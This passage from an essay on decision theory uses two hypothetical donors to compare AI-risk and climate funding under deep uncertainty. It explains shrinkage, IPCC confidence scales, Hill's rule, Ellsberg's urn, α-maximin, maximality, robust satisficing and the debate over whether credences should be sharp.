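An orthodox Bayesian can accept all of this and still deny that weight should affect a single choice. Suppose Omar thinks the rate of evasion is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. His credence that the next test will go wrong is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%. If he were certain that the rate was 5%, his credence would be the same, and so would the expected value of any bet on that test, because both depend only on the mean rate. The philosopher John Broome takes this view of climate policy. He tells people who lack firm probabilities to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) quotes this advice and disagrees with it.

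*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, an essay about acting on very uncertain long-run effects, supports this advice with evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 its author, after almost no research, gave a 10% chance that before 2019 another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone, and none did. Across many such questions, the author's average error score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. So precise guesses based on little evidence can be much better than chance, and someone who refused to act on them would miss many good bets.

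These questions had answers within a year or so, and forecasters could often start from how frequently similar things had happened. The essay's author thinks that questions about the distant future differ from them only in degree. That is hard to check, since nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes or the effects of preventing them. The forecasting results are a good reason to make a best guess about AI, but a much weaker reason to expect that guess to be accurate.

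### What it is worth to find out

On the orthodox view, the weight of evidence matters most before the choice, because it affects whether to look for more evidence first. The *value of information* is how much learning something would improve the expected result of a decision. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that the AI programme either cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 400 units, or does nothing. Omar thinks the two are equally likely, so he values the programme at 200. Ruth gives it a one in eight chance of working, so she values it at 50. They could learn which is true from a study before they donate.

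- Without the study, Omar funds the AI programme and expects 200 units. With it, he expects 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 90 = 245, because he can switch to the climate programme if the AI programme turns out to be useless. The study is worth 45 units to him.
- Without the study, Ruth funds the climate programme and expects 90 units. With it, she expects 0.125 × 400 + 0.875 × 90 = 128.75. The study is worth about 39 units to her.

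They rank the programmes in opposite orders but value the study almost equally. So Ruth has a reason to support research on AI risk even if she would never fund the programme itself. The figures are upper limits, because real studies are less reliable and take time. But if a thousand other donors face the same choice, one study can guide them all.

Thin evidence doesn't always make research worthwhile. If Omar were sure that the cut lay between 0.08 and 0.12 points, the programme would be worth between 160 and 240 units, and no finding within that range would change his choice. A study is also seldom worthwhile if it is unlikely to find anything. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* distinguishes *fragile* credences, which more investigation would probably change, from *resilient* ones, which it wouldn't. Someone's smallest movement might eventually cause or prevent a hurricane, but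 no amount of study would show which way to move. It is also very hard to tell whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future, but a decade's work would probably improve our guess.

For AI risk, this favours questions that researchers can make progress on, such as whether a safety method still works as systems become more capable, or whether people get worse at correcting those systems. Studies seem less able to show how many people would die after a given loss of control. Findings that arrive after companies have deployed dangerous systems are also too late to guide spending on preventing that deployment. Climate donors can apply the same test. A better estimate of how well farmers adapt to drought could change which programmes are worth funding, whereas further confirmation that humans are warming the planet would not.

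Other people argue that when evidence is weak, effort should be spread more widely. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, once scored the world's problems and warned that some scores could easily be wrong by a couple of points, where two points is roughly a factor of ten. *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (freedomandutility, 2022) argued that effective altruists should therefore work on a wider range of problems. One commenter suggested that if there is a 30% chance that AI is the best area to work in, about 30% of people should work in it, personal fit aside.

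Weak evidence alone is not a reason to spread people across causes. If 70% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are blue, someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses red 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time. Spreading out makes sense if each extra worker in a field achieves less than the last, or if people have different talents, but both reasons would apply even if we had excellent evidence. Another commenter pointed out that expecting to resolve the uncertainty is a reason to do more research on priorities, not to spread people across more causes.

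### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Errors in estimates do the most damage when people choose the best-looking option from a list. Suppose ten AI programmes and ten climate programmes are all worth exactly 50 units. Analysts' estimates are right on average, but the typical error (the standard deviation) is 150 units for AI and 10 for climate. The highest AI estimate will average about 281 units, and the highest climate estimate about 65. A donor who funds the programme with the highest estimate will nearly always choose an AI programme and be disappointed, although no analyst was biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

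In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* that donors should combine each estimate with what they already know about similar programmes. He complained that people who take estimates at face value neither penalise guesswork nor reward careful investigation, so a wild guess can beat a well-supported figure simply by being higher. The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means moving an estimate towards a prior expectation, and moving it further the less reliable it is. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves:

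adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the prior (how much programmes of this kind really vary) and e is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose the raw estimates are 200 and 90, with errors of 150 and 10 respectively, and the prior has a mean of 50 and a spread of 50.

- For the AI programme, w is 2,500 ÷ 25,000, or 0.1, and the adjusted value is 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 65.
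- For the climate programme, w is 2,500 ÷ 2,600, or about 0.96, and the adjusted value is 50 + 0.96 × 40, or about 88.

The climate programme now ranks first. If Omar keeps his 5% credence in a catastrophe and his figure of 200,000 units for the loss, the adjustment changes only how much he expects the programme to achieve. A value of 65 units means that it cuts the risk by 0.0325 points instead of 0.1. If Ruth shrinks her estimates and Omar doesn't, they have different effect credences, though he may mistake the difference for timidity on her part. Their disagreement therefore supports version (b) of the credence explanation.

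How much to shrink an estimate depends on the prior. If the spread of the prior were 100 instead of 50, the AI programme would be worth about 96 and the climate programme about 90, which puts AI first again. Reducing the error in the AI estimate from 150 to 80 would also put AI first. A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the prior, because it makes exceptional programmes extremely rare. If a few programmes do hundreds of times as much good as a typical one, a very high estimate is more likely to be right and should shrink less. Karnofsky later helped direct large grants to AI safety, so he evidently didn't think his argument ruled them out.

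Omar should also check whether his estimate of 0.1 points already includes this correction. If it was a considered judgement that allowed for how often such programmes fail, shrinking it again counts the same doubt twice. A commenter on freedomandutility's post similarly objected that if we discount every model for possible error without asking how its makers arrived at the numbers, we could then discount the result, and so on, until we had no particular belief left.

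### The IPCC's two scales

Shrinkage uses the weight of evidence only to find the right credence. A rival view holds that weight should still matter after that. IPCC reports make this possible by rating the probability of a finding on a *likelihood* scale and the evidence behind it on a separate *confidence* scale.

On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%, "virtually certain" means 99 to 100%, and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and the panel chooses one based on the amount, quality, variety and agreement of the evidence. Bradley and colleagues quote a finding from the panel's 2013 report that uses both scales: in the Northern Hemisphere, 1983 to 2012 was *likely* the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years, with *medium confidence*. When the panel gives only a likelihood, readers can assume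 that confidence is high or very high.

Confidence can be high even when the probability is low. The same report found with high confidence that climate sensitivity was extremely unlikely (0 to 5%) to be below 1°C, but with only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C.

The standard expected-value formula has no term for the second scale. Multiplying each probability by the confidence in it would not help, because the scale ranks high confidence above medium confidence without defining how much higher it is.

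### Hill's rule

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, proposed a three-step rule that needs only the order. His *Confidence and decision* (2013) starts from the maxim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence we should have in a probability judgement before we use it. Hill later applied the rule to the IPCC's findings with Bradley, a philosopher, and Helgeson.

1. Arrange your probability judgements by confidence. You may hold a precise figure with low confidence, a range around it with medium confidence, and a wider range with high confidence.
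2. Decide how much confidence the stakes require. Hill calls the link between the two a *cautiousness coefficient*, and it varies from person to person.
3. Judge the options using only the range you hold with that much confidence.

The third step still needs a way to choose between options using a range of probabilities. One way is to compare each option's lowest expected value across the range. Someone who always used the same range would be as cautious about a one-dollar bet as about a billion-dollar one, which is the excessive caution that Hill's rule is meant to avoid.

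Bradley and colleagues illustrate this by extending the finding about climate sensitivity. The chance that it exceeds 6°C is at most 10% with medium confidence and, in their example, at most 20% with high confidence. They invented the 20% because the IPCC doesn't report the same quantity at two confidence levels, though they recommend that it should. Suppose a barrier costs 15 units and would prevent a loss of 100 units if sensitivity is that high. With medium confidence, the expected loss without the barrier is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the barrier isn't worth building. With high confidence, the expected loss could be as much as 0.2 × 100 = 20, which would justify building it. Medium confidence may be enough if a unit is ten dollars, but if it is a thousand lives, we should demand high confidence and build. An expected value calculation would treat both cases the same, because multiplying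 every cost and benefit by the same number never changes which option has the higher expected value.

### Ruth and Omar under the rule

AI risk has no established confidence ratings like the IPCC's, so the ranges in the next table are invented. They represent judgements that Ruth and Omar might share about the two programmes. The table also gives the worst expected value in each range.

| Confidence required | Cut in AI risk | AI programme at worst | Climate programme's chance of success | Climate programme at worst | Ranked first |
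|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 points | 200 | 90% | 90 | AI |
| Medium | 0.05 to 0.12 points | 100 | 85 to 92% | 85 | AI |
| High | 0.01 to 0.15 points | 20 | 80 to 95% | 80 | Climate |

The AI programme ranks first until the decision requires high confidence. The order then reverses because the AI programme's range of possible values widens much more than the climate programme's. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) develops another version, in which our preferences are indeterminate when we have less confidence than the stakes require. With high confidence, the AI programme could be worth anything from 20 to 300 units and the climate programme from 80 to 95, so neither would rank first on Hill's version.

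Caution favoured action in the case of the barrier because a wider range for the danger makes protection look more valuable. Here it favours the better-understood programme, because the uncertainty is about what a remedy achieves, and a wider range for that makes the remedy look worse. Hill's rule therefore gives no general reason to take AI risk more or less seriously.

Suppose Ruth and Omar agree on every figure in the table and on the value of every outcome, but Ruth demands high confidence for this decision and Omar only medium. They will choose different programmes. Hill classes the cautiousness coefficient as a taste rather than a belief, because it concerns how willing people are to rely on judgements they aren't sure of. So even version (c) of the credence explanation doesn't cover a difference in caution.

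Ruth and Omar could also be equally cautious and have the same best guesses, but differ in how sure they are of those guesses. At medium confidence, Ruth's range for the cut in AI risk might go down to 0.01 points, while Omar's goes down only to 0.05. Under the definition used so far, this isn't a difference in credence, because both would give the same number if asked, but it could be under another definition.

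Separating belief from caution is useful for public decisions because scientists can report what they believe and how confidently, and leave elected politicians to decide how cautious to be. At present IPCC authors partly make that choice themselves when they decide whether to report a narrow range with medium confidence or a wider one with high confidence. Some other decision rules use a single set of probabilities to represent both the evidence and the person's caution, so it is hard to tell whether a wide range reflects weak evidence or strong caution.

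### Objections to the rule

The classic argument for precise credences is that people who break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill answers that his rule avoids this because it lets a person have different prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, but refuse to sell that bet for less than $800,000. If the prize were one dollar, the same person might pay well over ten cents. Neither choice looks irrational. There is also a dispute about whether people who choose like this get into trouble over a series of decisions, and Hill argues mainly that the rule's advantages under severe uncertainty outweigh any such problem.

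An orthodox Bayesian will also object that, by her own best guess, Ruth gives up 200 units for 90 when she chooses the climate programme. Her worst-case comparison allows for the AI programme doing less than she expects, but not for it doing more. Hill can reply that she has too little confidence in her best guess to use it in such an important decision. But the forecasting results suggest that guesses are often better than chance. If hers are, she will probably do less good over many such decisions than someone who acts on those guesses.

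The rule is hard to apply across two fields because it assumes that "high confidence" means the same to everyone who reports it. Bradley and colleagues admit that no common scale yet ensures this even among IPCC author teams, and ensuring it between climate scientists and AI researchers would be harder still. In the table, Omar could put AI first at every level if AI researchers simply relabelled their narrower "medium confidence" range as "high confidence".

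Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, set out how the IPCC could make its two scales more consistent and easier to use in decisions. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel couldn't apply the proposed model coherently and that trying to do so might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, replied to a published comment that also recommended against adopting the model. If the proposal failed at the IPCC, Hill's rule would lack the reported confidence levels that make it practical for climate decisions, though the rule itself would not be refuted.

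The rule also doesn't define the stakes. They could be what Omar's thousand dollars can change, which is modest and would let him act on his best guess, or the harm the catastrophe would do, which is enormous and would require much more confidence. The first reading seems more natural for a small donor, but it can make the choice of programme depend on how the money is divided. A thousand donors with Omar's beliefs could each treat giving a thousand dollars as a minor decision and fund AI work, while a foundation with the same beliefs and a million dollars treated its decision as a major one and funded climate work. We could avoid this by measuring the stakes for all the donors together, but then Omar would need to know how much the others were giving before he could decide how confident he needs to be.

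## Choosing when no single probability is justified

Hill's rule is for people who can sort their probability judgements by confidence. Ruth and Omar may be unable to do that, and might agree only that the AI programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by between 0.01 and 0.2 percentage points. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this position. Much of their work goes back to a puzzle about an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

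### Ellsberg's urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose one bet from each pair:

- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black;
- $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow.

Many people choose "red" from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. These are the bets with known chances of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

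No single set of credences fits both choices. Anyone who prefers betting on red to betting on black because of its expected value must think black is less likely than red. But yellow wins with either bet in the second pair, so anyone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" for the same reason must think black is more likely than red. A difference in values can't explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

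*Ambiguity* exists when the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and *ambiguity aversion* is a preference for options whose probabilities are known. An orthodox Bayesian can call this preference a mistake, because we have no more reason to expect black than yellow, so each should get a credence of one third, which makes the two bets in each pair equally good. That argument works fairly well for an urn, but the AI programme has no such symmetry. If we treat every cut between 0.01 and 0.2 points as equally likely, the programme is worth 210 units. If we instead treat equal proportional steps as equally likely, so that a cut between 0.01 and 0.02 is as probable as one between 0.1 and 0.2, it is worth about 127. Neither assumption is obviously the neutral one.

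### The lowest and highest expected values

Ruth and Omar can use a *set* of probability functions instead of choosing one probability. The set contains every function that their evidence doesn't rule out, and each function gives a definite probability to every outcome. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences. Climate scientists do something similar, as Buchak notes. If three plausible models give different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists generally report the spread instead of the average.

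Each function in the set gives every option an expected value. *α-maximin*, the rule Buchak uses for ambiguity, combines the lowest and the highest:

value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures a person's attitude to ambiguity. Someone with an α of 0 considers only the lowest expected value, and someone with an α of 1 only the highest. Anyone with an α below 0.5 is averse to ambiguity.

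Suppose Ruth and Omar also agree that the climate programme's chance of success is between 80% and 100%. We count only the good each programme adds to a fixed status quo, since the calculations can change if the status quo is uncertain. The AI programme is then worth between 20 and 400 units, and the climate programme between 80 and 100.

| α | AI programme | Climate programme | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
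| 0 | 20 | 80 | Climate |
| 0.1 (Ruth) | 58 | 82 | Climate |
| 1/6 | 83.3 | 83.3 | Tie |
| 0.3 (Omar) | 134 | 86 | AI |
| 0.5 | 210 | 90 | AI |

Ruth and Omar have the same set of probabilities and the same values, but they rank the programmes in opposite orders. Version (c) of the credence explanation therefore fails here, as it did when they differed in caution under Hill's rule, though this time the size of the stakes plays no part. Both are averse to ambiguity, so a survey that measured only whether people dislike unknown odds would miss the difference between them.

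This choice alone doesn't rule out the credence explanation, that Ruth just has a low effect credence. Someone sure that the AI programme cuts the risk by 0.029 points, which is worth 58 units, would choose the same way. We can test the explanation by offering her bets on Ellsberg's urn. With an α of 0.1, she values a $100 bet on black at $6.67 and a $100 bet against black at $40. These values add up to $46.67, even though the two bets together are certain to pay $100. If she had a single credence in black and valued each bet at its expected payout, her values would add up to $100.

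The AI programme loses only when ambiguity aversion is strong, because its midpoint is so much higher. Buchak compares programmes with equal midpoints. One adds 1 unit for certain, and another reduces the chance of losing 100 units by between, say, 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so it adds between 0.5 and 1.5 units. At an α of 0.25, the uncertain programme is worth 0.75, and any α below 0.5 ranks the certain one higher. She finds that ambiguity counts just as heavily against a programme that might slightly raise the chance of something wonderful, such as settling other planets, so ambiguity aversion gives no special reason to prevent disasters.

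It can give a reason to split a donation, as Buchak also shows. Suppose the two ranges are linked, so that if powerful AI comes soon, the AI programme is worth 400 and the climate programme 80, and if it comes late, they are worth 20 and 100. If Ruth gives everything to the climate programme, she expects 80 or 100 units. If she moves $50 of her thousand dollars to the AI programme, she expects 96 units either way:

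- AI comes soon: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 400 = 96
- AI comes late: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96

With Ruth's α of 0.1, this split is better than any other. Expected value alone would never favour a split here, because the example has no diminishing returns. Her reason to split would also disappear if better evidence showed when AI was coming.

### The smooth ambiguity model

α-maximin ignores everything between the two extremes. The *smooth ambiguity model*, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, counts the whole range. It calculates an expected value from each probability function, applies a curve that rises more and more slowly to those values, and then averages the results, using a weight for how plausible each function is. Because of the curve, a low expected value hurts more than an equally high one helps.

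Suppose Ruth and Omar think the two ends of each range are equally plausible and use a logarithm as the curve. The AI programme is then worth √(20 × 400), and the climate programme √(80 × 100). Both equal √8,000, or about 89, so the programmes tie. If the curve bends more than a logarithm, climate ranks first, and if it bends less, AI does. The model separates how plausible people find each probability function from how much they dislike ambiguity, and two people can differ in either.

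Economists use this model and its relatives to study climate policy. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2023) combines nine models of how carbon builds up in the air with 16 models of how temperature responds, to make 144 climate models. The most sensitive predicts nearly three times as much warming per tonne of carbon as the least sensitive. The paper calculates how much an economy should invest in dirty capital, clean capital and research if its planner is averse to ambiguity and worries that every model may be wrong. The paper is preliminary, but it finds that these doubts substantially change the best investments.

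Climate economists have physical models to put weights on. Nobody has a comparable set of tested models of how safety research affects the chance of an AI catastrophe, so Ruth and Omar would have to invent the weights as well as the range. If their uncertainty is deep, they may have no better grounds for the weights than for a single probability.

### When neither programme ranks first

The *maximality* rule, which uses neither weights nor an α, counts one option as better than another only if every probability function in the set gives it a higher expected value. Some functions in the set Ruth and Omar share give the AI programme a higher expected value and others give the climate programme a higher one. Neither programme is therefore better under this rule, and Ruth and Omar may choose either.

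Maximality allows either choice without treating the two programmes as equal. If they were equal, adding 5 units to the climate programme would put it ahead. Under maximality it wouldn't, because 85 to 105 units is still neither better nor worse than 20 to 400. Ruth could fund climate and Omar AI even if they shared all their beliefs and values and used the same rule. But neither would rank the programmes, and each would have to accept the other's choice as reasonable. The credence explanation is about people who think one problem deserves priority, so it doesn't cover this case.

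In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that maximality undermines many of the priority rankings that effective altruists accept. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that spending roughly $760 to $3,200 on nets does as much good as saving a young child's life. The nets look far better, but saving children also affects the size of the future population, and studies disagree about in which direction. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up invention, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction.

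Mogensen cites an estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, so even a tiny change in that risk might matter more than the lives the nets save directly. He therefore thinks that a reasonable set of probability functions will include at least one on which granting wishes does more good. If so, the nets don't rank first under maximality.

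Mogensen expects work on AI risk to face the same problem. We have no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and people have a poor record of guessing what works in areas where researchers can check. He says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

He admits that he can't prove the set has to be so wide, and he relies partly on intuition. His argument also depends on the far future outweighing everything nearer. Ruth, who gives future people little weight, could reject that premise and keep her ranking of the two charities. Omar's ranking of AI over climate is more vulnerable to the argument, because most of the loss he counts falls on future people.

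Maximality also permits some strange choices. Suppose we add a third programme to the earlier example with linked ranges, worth 90 units whether AI comes soon or late. It is never the best option, because the AI programme is worth 400 if AI comes soon and the climate programme is worth 100 if it comes late. But neither programme beats it in both cases, so maximality permits it. A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits only options that are best according to at least one function in the set, so it excludes the third programme. Mogensen hesitates to adopt E-admissibility because it doesn't allow the common pair of choices from Ellsberg's urn, and he isn't convinced that those choices are irrational.

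### Robust satisficing

Another objection to maximality is that a single probability function can prevent a ranking. If the AI programme came first on 999 functions out of 1,000 and the climate programme came first on one, the programmes would still be unranked. α-maximin evaluates each option using at most two functions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines *robust satisficing*, a rule that takes into account how many functions favour each option. We first decide what result is good enough, then choose the option that is good enough on the largest share of the functions.

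The idea comes from Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at RAND developed. In a 2000 study, two of them compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together. They simulated the economy with 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either clean technology improved with scale or people learned about it by using it. The researchers could find out which assumptions mattered without agreeing on a probability for each combination.

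For Ruth and Omar, the result depends on what counts as good enough:

- If 70 units is enough, the climate programme qualifies everywhere in its range. The AI programme qualifies only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.035 points, which covers about 87% of its range. Climate ranks first.
- If they need 150 units, the climate programme never qualifies, and the AI programme does in about 66% of its range. AI ranks first.

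The order changes at about 83 units. RAND's researchers don't say how to choose the threshold, so Ruth and Omar could agree on the set and on the value of every outcome but still choose different thresholds.

RAND's method often measures performance by *regret*, the difference between an option's result and the best result available. This measure favours the AI programme. With the linked ranges, choosing the climate programme leads to regret of up to 320 units if AI comes soon, while choosing the AI programme leads to at most 80 if AI comes late. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining "good enough" by regret. A donor who wants to avoid a poor result and one who wants to avoid a missed opportunity could both call their choice robust, but they would fund different programmes.

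Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing it with approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 40% of a committee favours a carbon tax, and 60% favours combining the tax with a subsidy. If there are two versions of the combined policy and each member votes only for the best option, the 60% may split evenly between the two versions, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most members who like one version will also accept the other, so the split doesn't decide the result. Support could split in the same way if donors compared one climate programme with several similar AI programmes.

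A more basic worry is that "87% of the range" looks like a probability. If Ruth treats equal parts of the range as equally likely, she can average over them, value the AI programme at 210 units, and do without a special rule. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the probability functions in the set need not be rival guesses, exactly one of which is correct. If the set as a whole is the right response to the evidence, a measure of its parts isn't a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this answer is. It also doesn't help people who count possible futures instead of probability functions, as RAND's method usually does, because exactly one future will happen.

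### The precautionary principle

Governments endorsed a form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and people appeal to it over both climate change and AI. The principle is roughly that avoiding catastrophe should be the main concern, even if that means giving up large benefits. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the principle becomes incoherent once it is stated precisely. Critics replied that he had assumed people could compare any two probabilities and any two outcomes, which they can't do in the cases the principle is meant for. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves two impossibility results without those assumptions.

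The first is about a strict version of the principle, which requires us to reject whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe and to treat two options as tied if catastrophe is equally likely. Suppose two AI policies each carry a 3% risk of catastrophe. One has a 2% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of a lesser collapse, while the other has a 1% risk of extinction and a 2% risk of the collapse. The strict version treats them as tied. But making the worse outcome less likely and the milder one more likely should surely count as an improvement, so we can't accept both that idea and the strict version. Advocates of precaution can avoid this conflict fairly easily by dropping the rule about ties, as Stewart partly concedes.

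The second result is about a weaker principle, which forbids an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely to end in catastrophe than the alternative, the catastrophes are comparable, and neither is negligibly unlikely. Stewart shows that this conflicts with the idea that people should sometimes accept a larger risk in return for other benefits. The principle is false if there is even one pair of options with the same possible outcomes where the riskier one is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

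The proof is short because the exception is almost exactly what the principle forbids. Someone who believes that no benefit could justify such a risk will deny that there are exceptions, but that belief is hard to defend in the case of AI. Stewart asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay large improvements to millions of lives. Most people would accept a somewhat higher risk for large enough improvements, though they would disagree about how much higher.

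The weaker principle would probably not rank the two programmes in the standing example. Choosing climate leaves the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% when it could be 4.9%, and few people would call that sufficiently more likely. We could also combine precaution with expected value in two steps, but then the order matters:

- Stewart describes a rule that first keeps only E-admissible options and then picks the one with the highest minimum expected value. Both programmes pass the first step, and climate wins the second by 80 to 20.
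- The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors would have us avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected value afterwards. On a simple reading this favours AI, because only the AI programme lowers the risk of the catastrophe.

Stewart's order reflects caution about wasting the money, and Bartha's reflects caution about the catastrophe itself. So when someone defends a priority as cautious, we still need to ask which risk they want to avoid.

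### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a wide set of probabilities covers only outcomes that someone has described. *Unawareness* means overlooking a possibility that matters to a decision. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future would not have thought of funding early science, because nobody had any idea what an industrial revolution would do. People choosing between climate and AI work may be missing something just as important. For example, funding research into reflecting sunlight to cool the planet may affect wars and political institutions in ways that no current model includes.

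One response is to add a catch-all outcome, "something we haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value. The value is hard to choose because our evidence about unknown benefits and harms conflicts. New technologies may have had more unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits, which counts against intervening. But we may also notice objections to acting more readily than objections to doing nothing, which would make interventions look worse than they are. DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that when evidence conflicts like this and we have no principle for weighing it, our estimate should be severely indeterminate, not zero, as it would be if the unknown benefits and harms cancelled out.

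How the two causes rank depends on the decision rule. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that the known effects of the AI programme are worth exactly 200 units and those of the climate programme exactly 90. Each programme may also have unknown effects worth anywhere from −100 to 100 units, and one programme's unknown effects are unrelated to the other's. Under maximality, neither programme ranks above the other, because the AI programme could be worth 100 units while the climate programme is worth 190. Under α-maximin, the unknown effects change both totals by the same amount, so the AI programme still leads by 110 units at every α. The argument that unawareness leaves altruists with no reason to prefer any action therefore requires a rule like maximality as well as very indeterminate beliefs.

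AI work may well have a wider range of unknown effects than climate work, because it is newer and deals with systems that don't exist yet. If so, an ambiguity-averse donor has a further reason to prefer climate work. But much of the good that AI safety researchers do might come from discovering possibilities that nobody has considered, and the known effects in the example leave that out. RAND's method is partly meant to produce this kind of discovery, since participants are asked to keep adding new futures and strategies to the analysis.

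### Should credences be sharp?

All these rules assume that a rational person can do without a definite probability, except the smooth ambiguity model, which brings back second-order weights. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used a pair of bets to argue that perfectly rational people always have definite credences. Suppose Ruth's credence that machines will outdo people at every task by 2042 spans 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets in quick succession, and she knows in advance that both are coming.

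- Bet A pays $15 if machines *don't* do this by 2042 and costs her $10 if they do. Its expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50.
- Bet B pays $15 if they do and costs her $10 if they don't. Its expected value runs from −$7.50 to $10.

If she takes both bets, she is certain to gain $5. But maximality permits her to refuse the first bet and then the second, giving up that sure gain. Someone who chooses by expected value with a single credence would always take at least one of them, because bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%.

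Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that people without sharp credences can still make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga does not establish his case. One way to answer Elga is to judge whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both according to every function in Ruth's set, so she should rule out refusing both and stick to that. If she refuses bet A, she then has to take bet B, though someone with the same evidence who was never offered bet A could refuse it. This is a little odd, but it seems a smaller fault than giving up $5.

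Someone with an α of 0 avoids Elga's trap by looking ahead. Ruth would see that if she took bet A, she would also take bet B to guarantee the $5, and that if she refused bet A, she would refuse bet B and get nothing. So she would take both. But a person who considers only the lowest expected value has a different problem, which we can show with Ellsberg's urn.

Suppose someone who follows the worst-case rule has bet on black or yellow, which has a known 2 in 3 chance of winning $100. Before she learns the result, she is offered the chance to hear whether the ball is yellow and then switch to a bet on red or yellow for free. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so she will switch because red has the better worst case. Whatever she hears, she will end up with the equivalent of a bet on red or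 yellow, which she now values at only $33 because the urn may contain no yellow balls. She would therefore pay up to about $33 *not* to be told. Mogensen counts such behaviour against the worst-case rule. It would be a serious fault in a donor, who might avoid a free study of AI safety to keep herself from changing her mind.

If Elga is right that rational people should have sharp credences, and they should also choose by expected value, then Ruth's α of 0.1 is a mistake and version (c) is true of fully rational people. But the credence explanation is about actual people, many of whom make Ellsberg's choices whether or not they should, so even a sound argument for sharp credences would not show that Ruth has one.

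*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Elga's paper under the same title, applies his conclusion to unawareness. Its author agrees that credences should be sharp, and so isn't worried by the argument that we have no reason to prefer one altruistic action to another. Elga's argument gives people a reason to settle on a number, but no way to choose which one. Ruth might settle on a cut of 0.03 points and Omar on 0.15, with the same evidence and no way of showing that either is better. They would then disagree about an effect credence, and the credence explanation would be correct but not very informative, because neither had a good reason for their number.

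DiGiovanni's case for indeterminate beliefs is strongest here, since a precise number would hide how arbitrary it was. But the ends of a range are arbitrary too. If the top of the range for the AI programme were 0.1 points instead of 0.2, its highest expected value would be 200 units, and climate would rank first for anyone with an α below 3/8, rather than below 1/6. Omar, whose α is 0.3, would then give to the climate programme even though his attitude to ambiguity hadn't changed. If the bottom of the range were 0.04 points instead of 0.01, AI would rank first for everyone with an α above 0, so even Ruth would fund it.

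There is no accepted method for drawing these edges. Mogensen repeats a counterexample by the philosopher James Joyce to the obvious method, which is to include every probability that the evidence leaves open. You draw a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. Your coin could have any bias, but your credence in heads should clearly be 50%, not a range from 0 to 100%. Some defenders of ranges prefer fuzzy edges, so that a probability function can belong to the set to a degree. This avoids a sudden jump between 0.2 and 0.201 points, but α-maximin still requires a lowest and a highest value, so Ruth and Omar would have to decide how far into the fuzzy region to look.

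## Caution about outcomes and caution about one's own contribution

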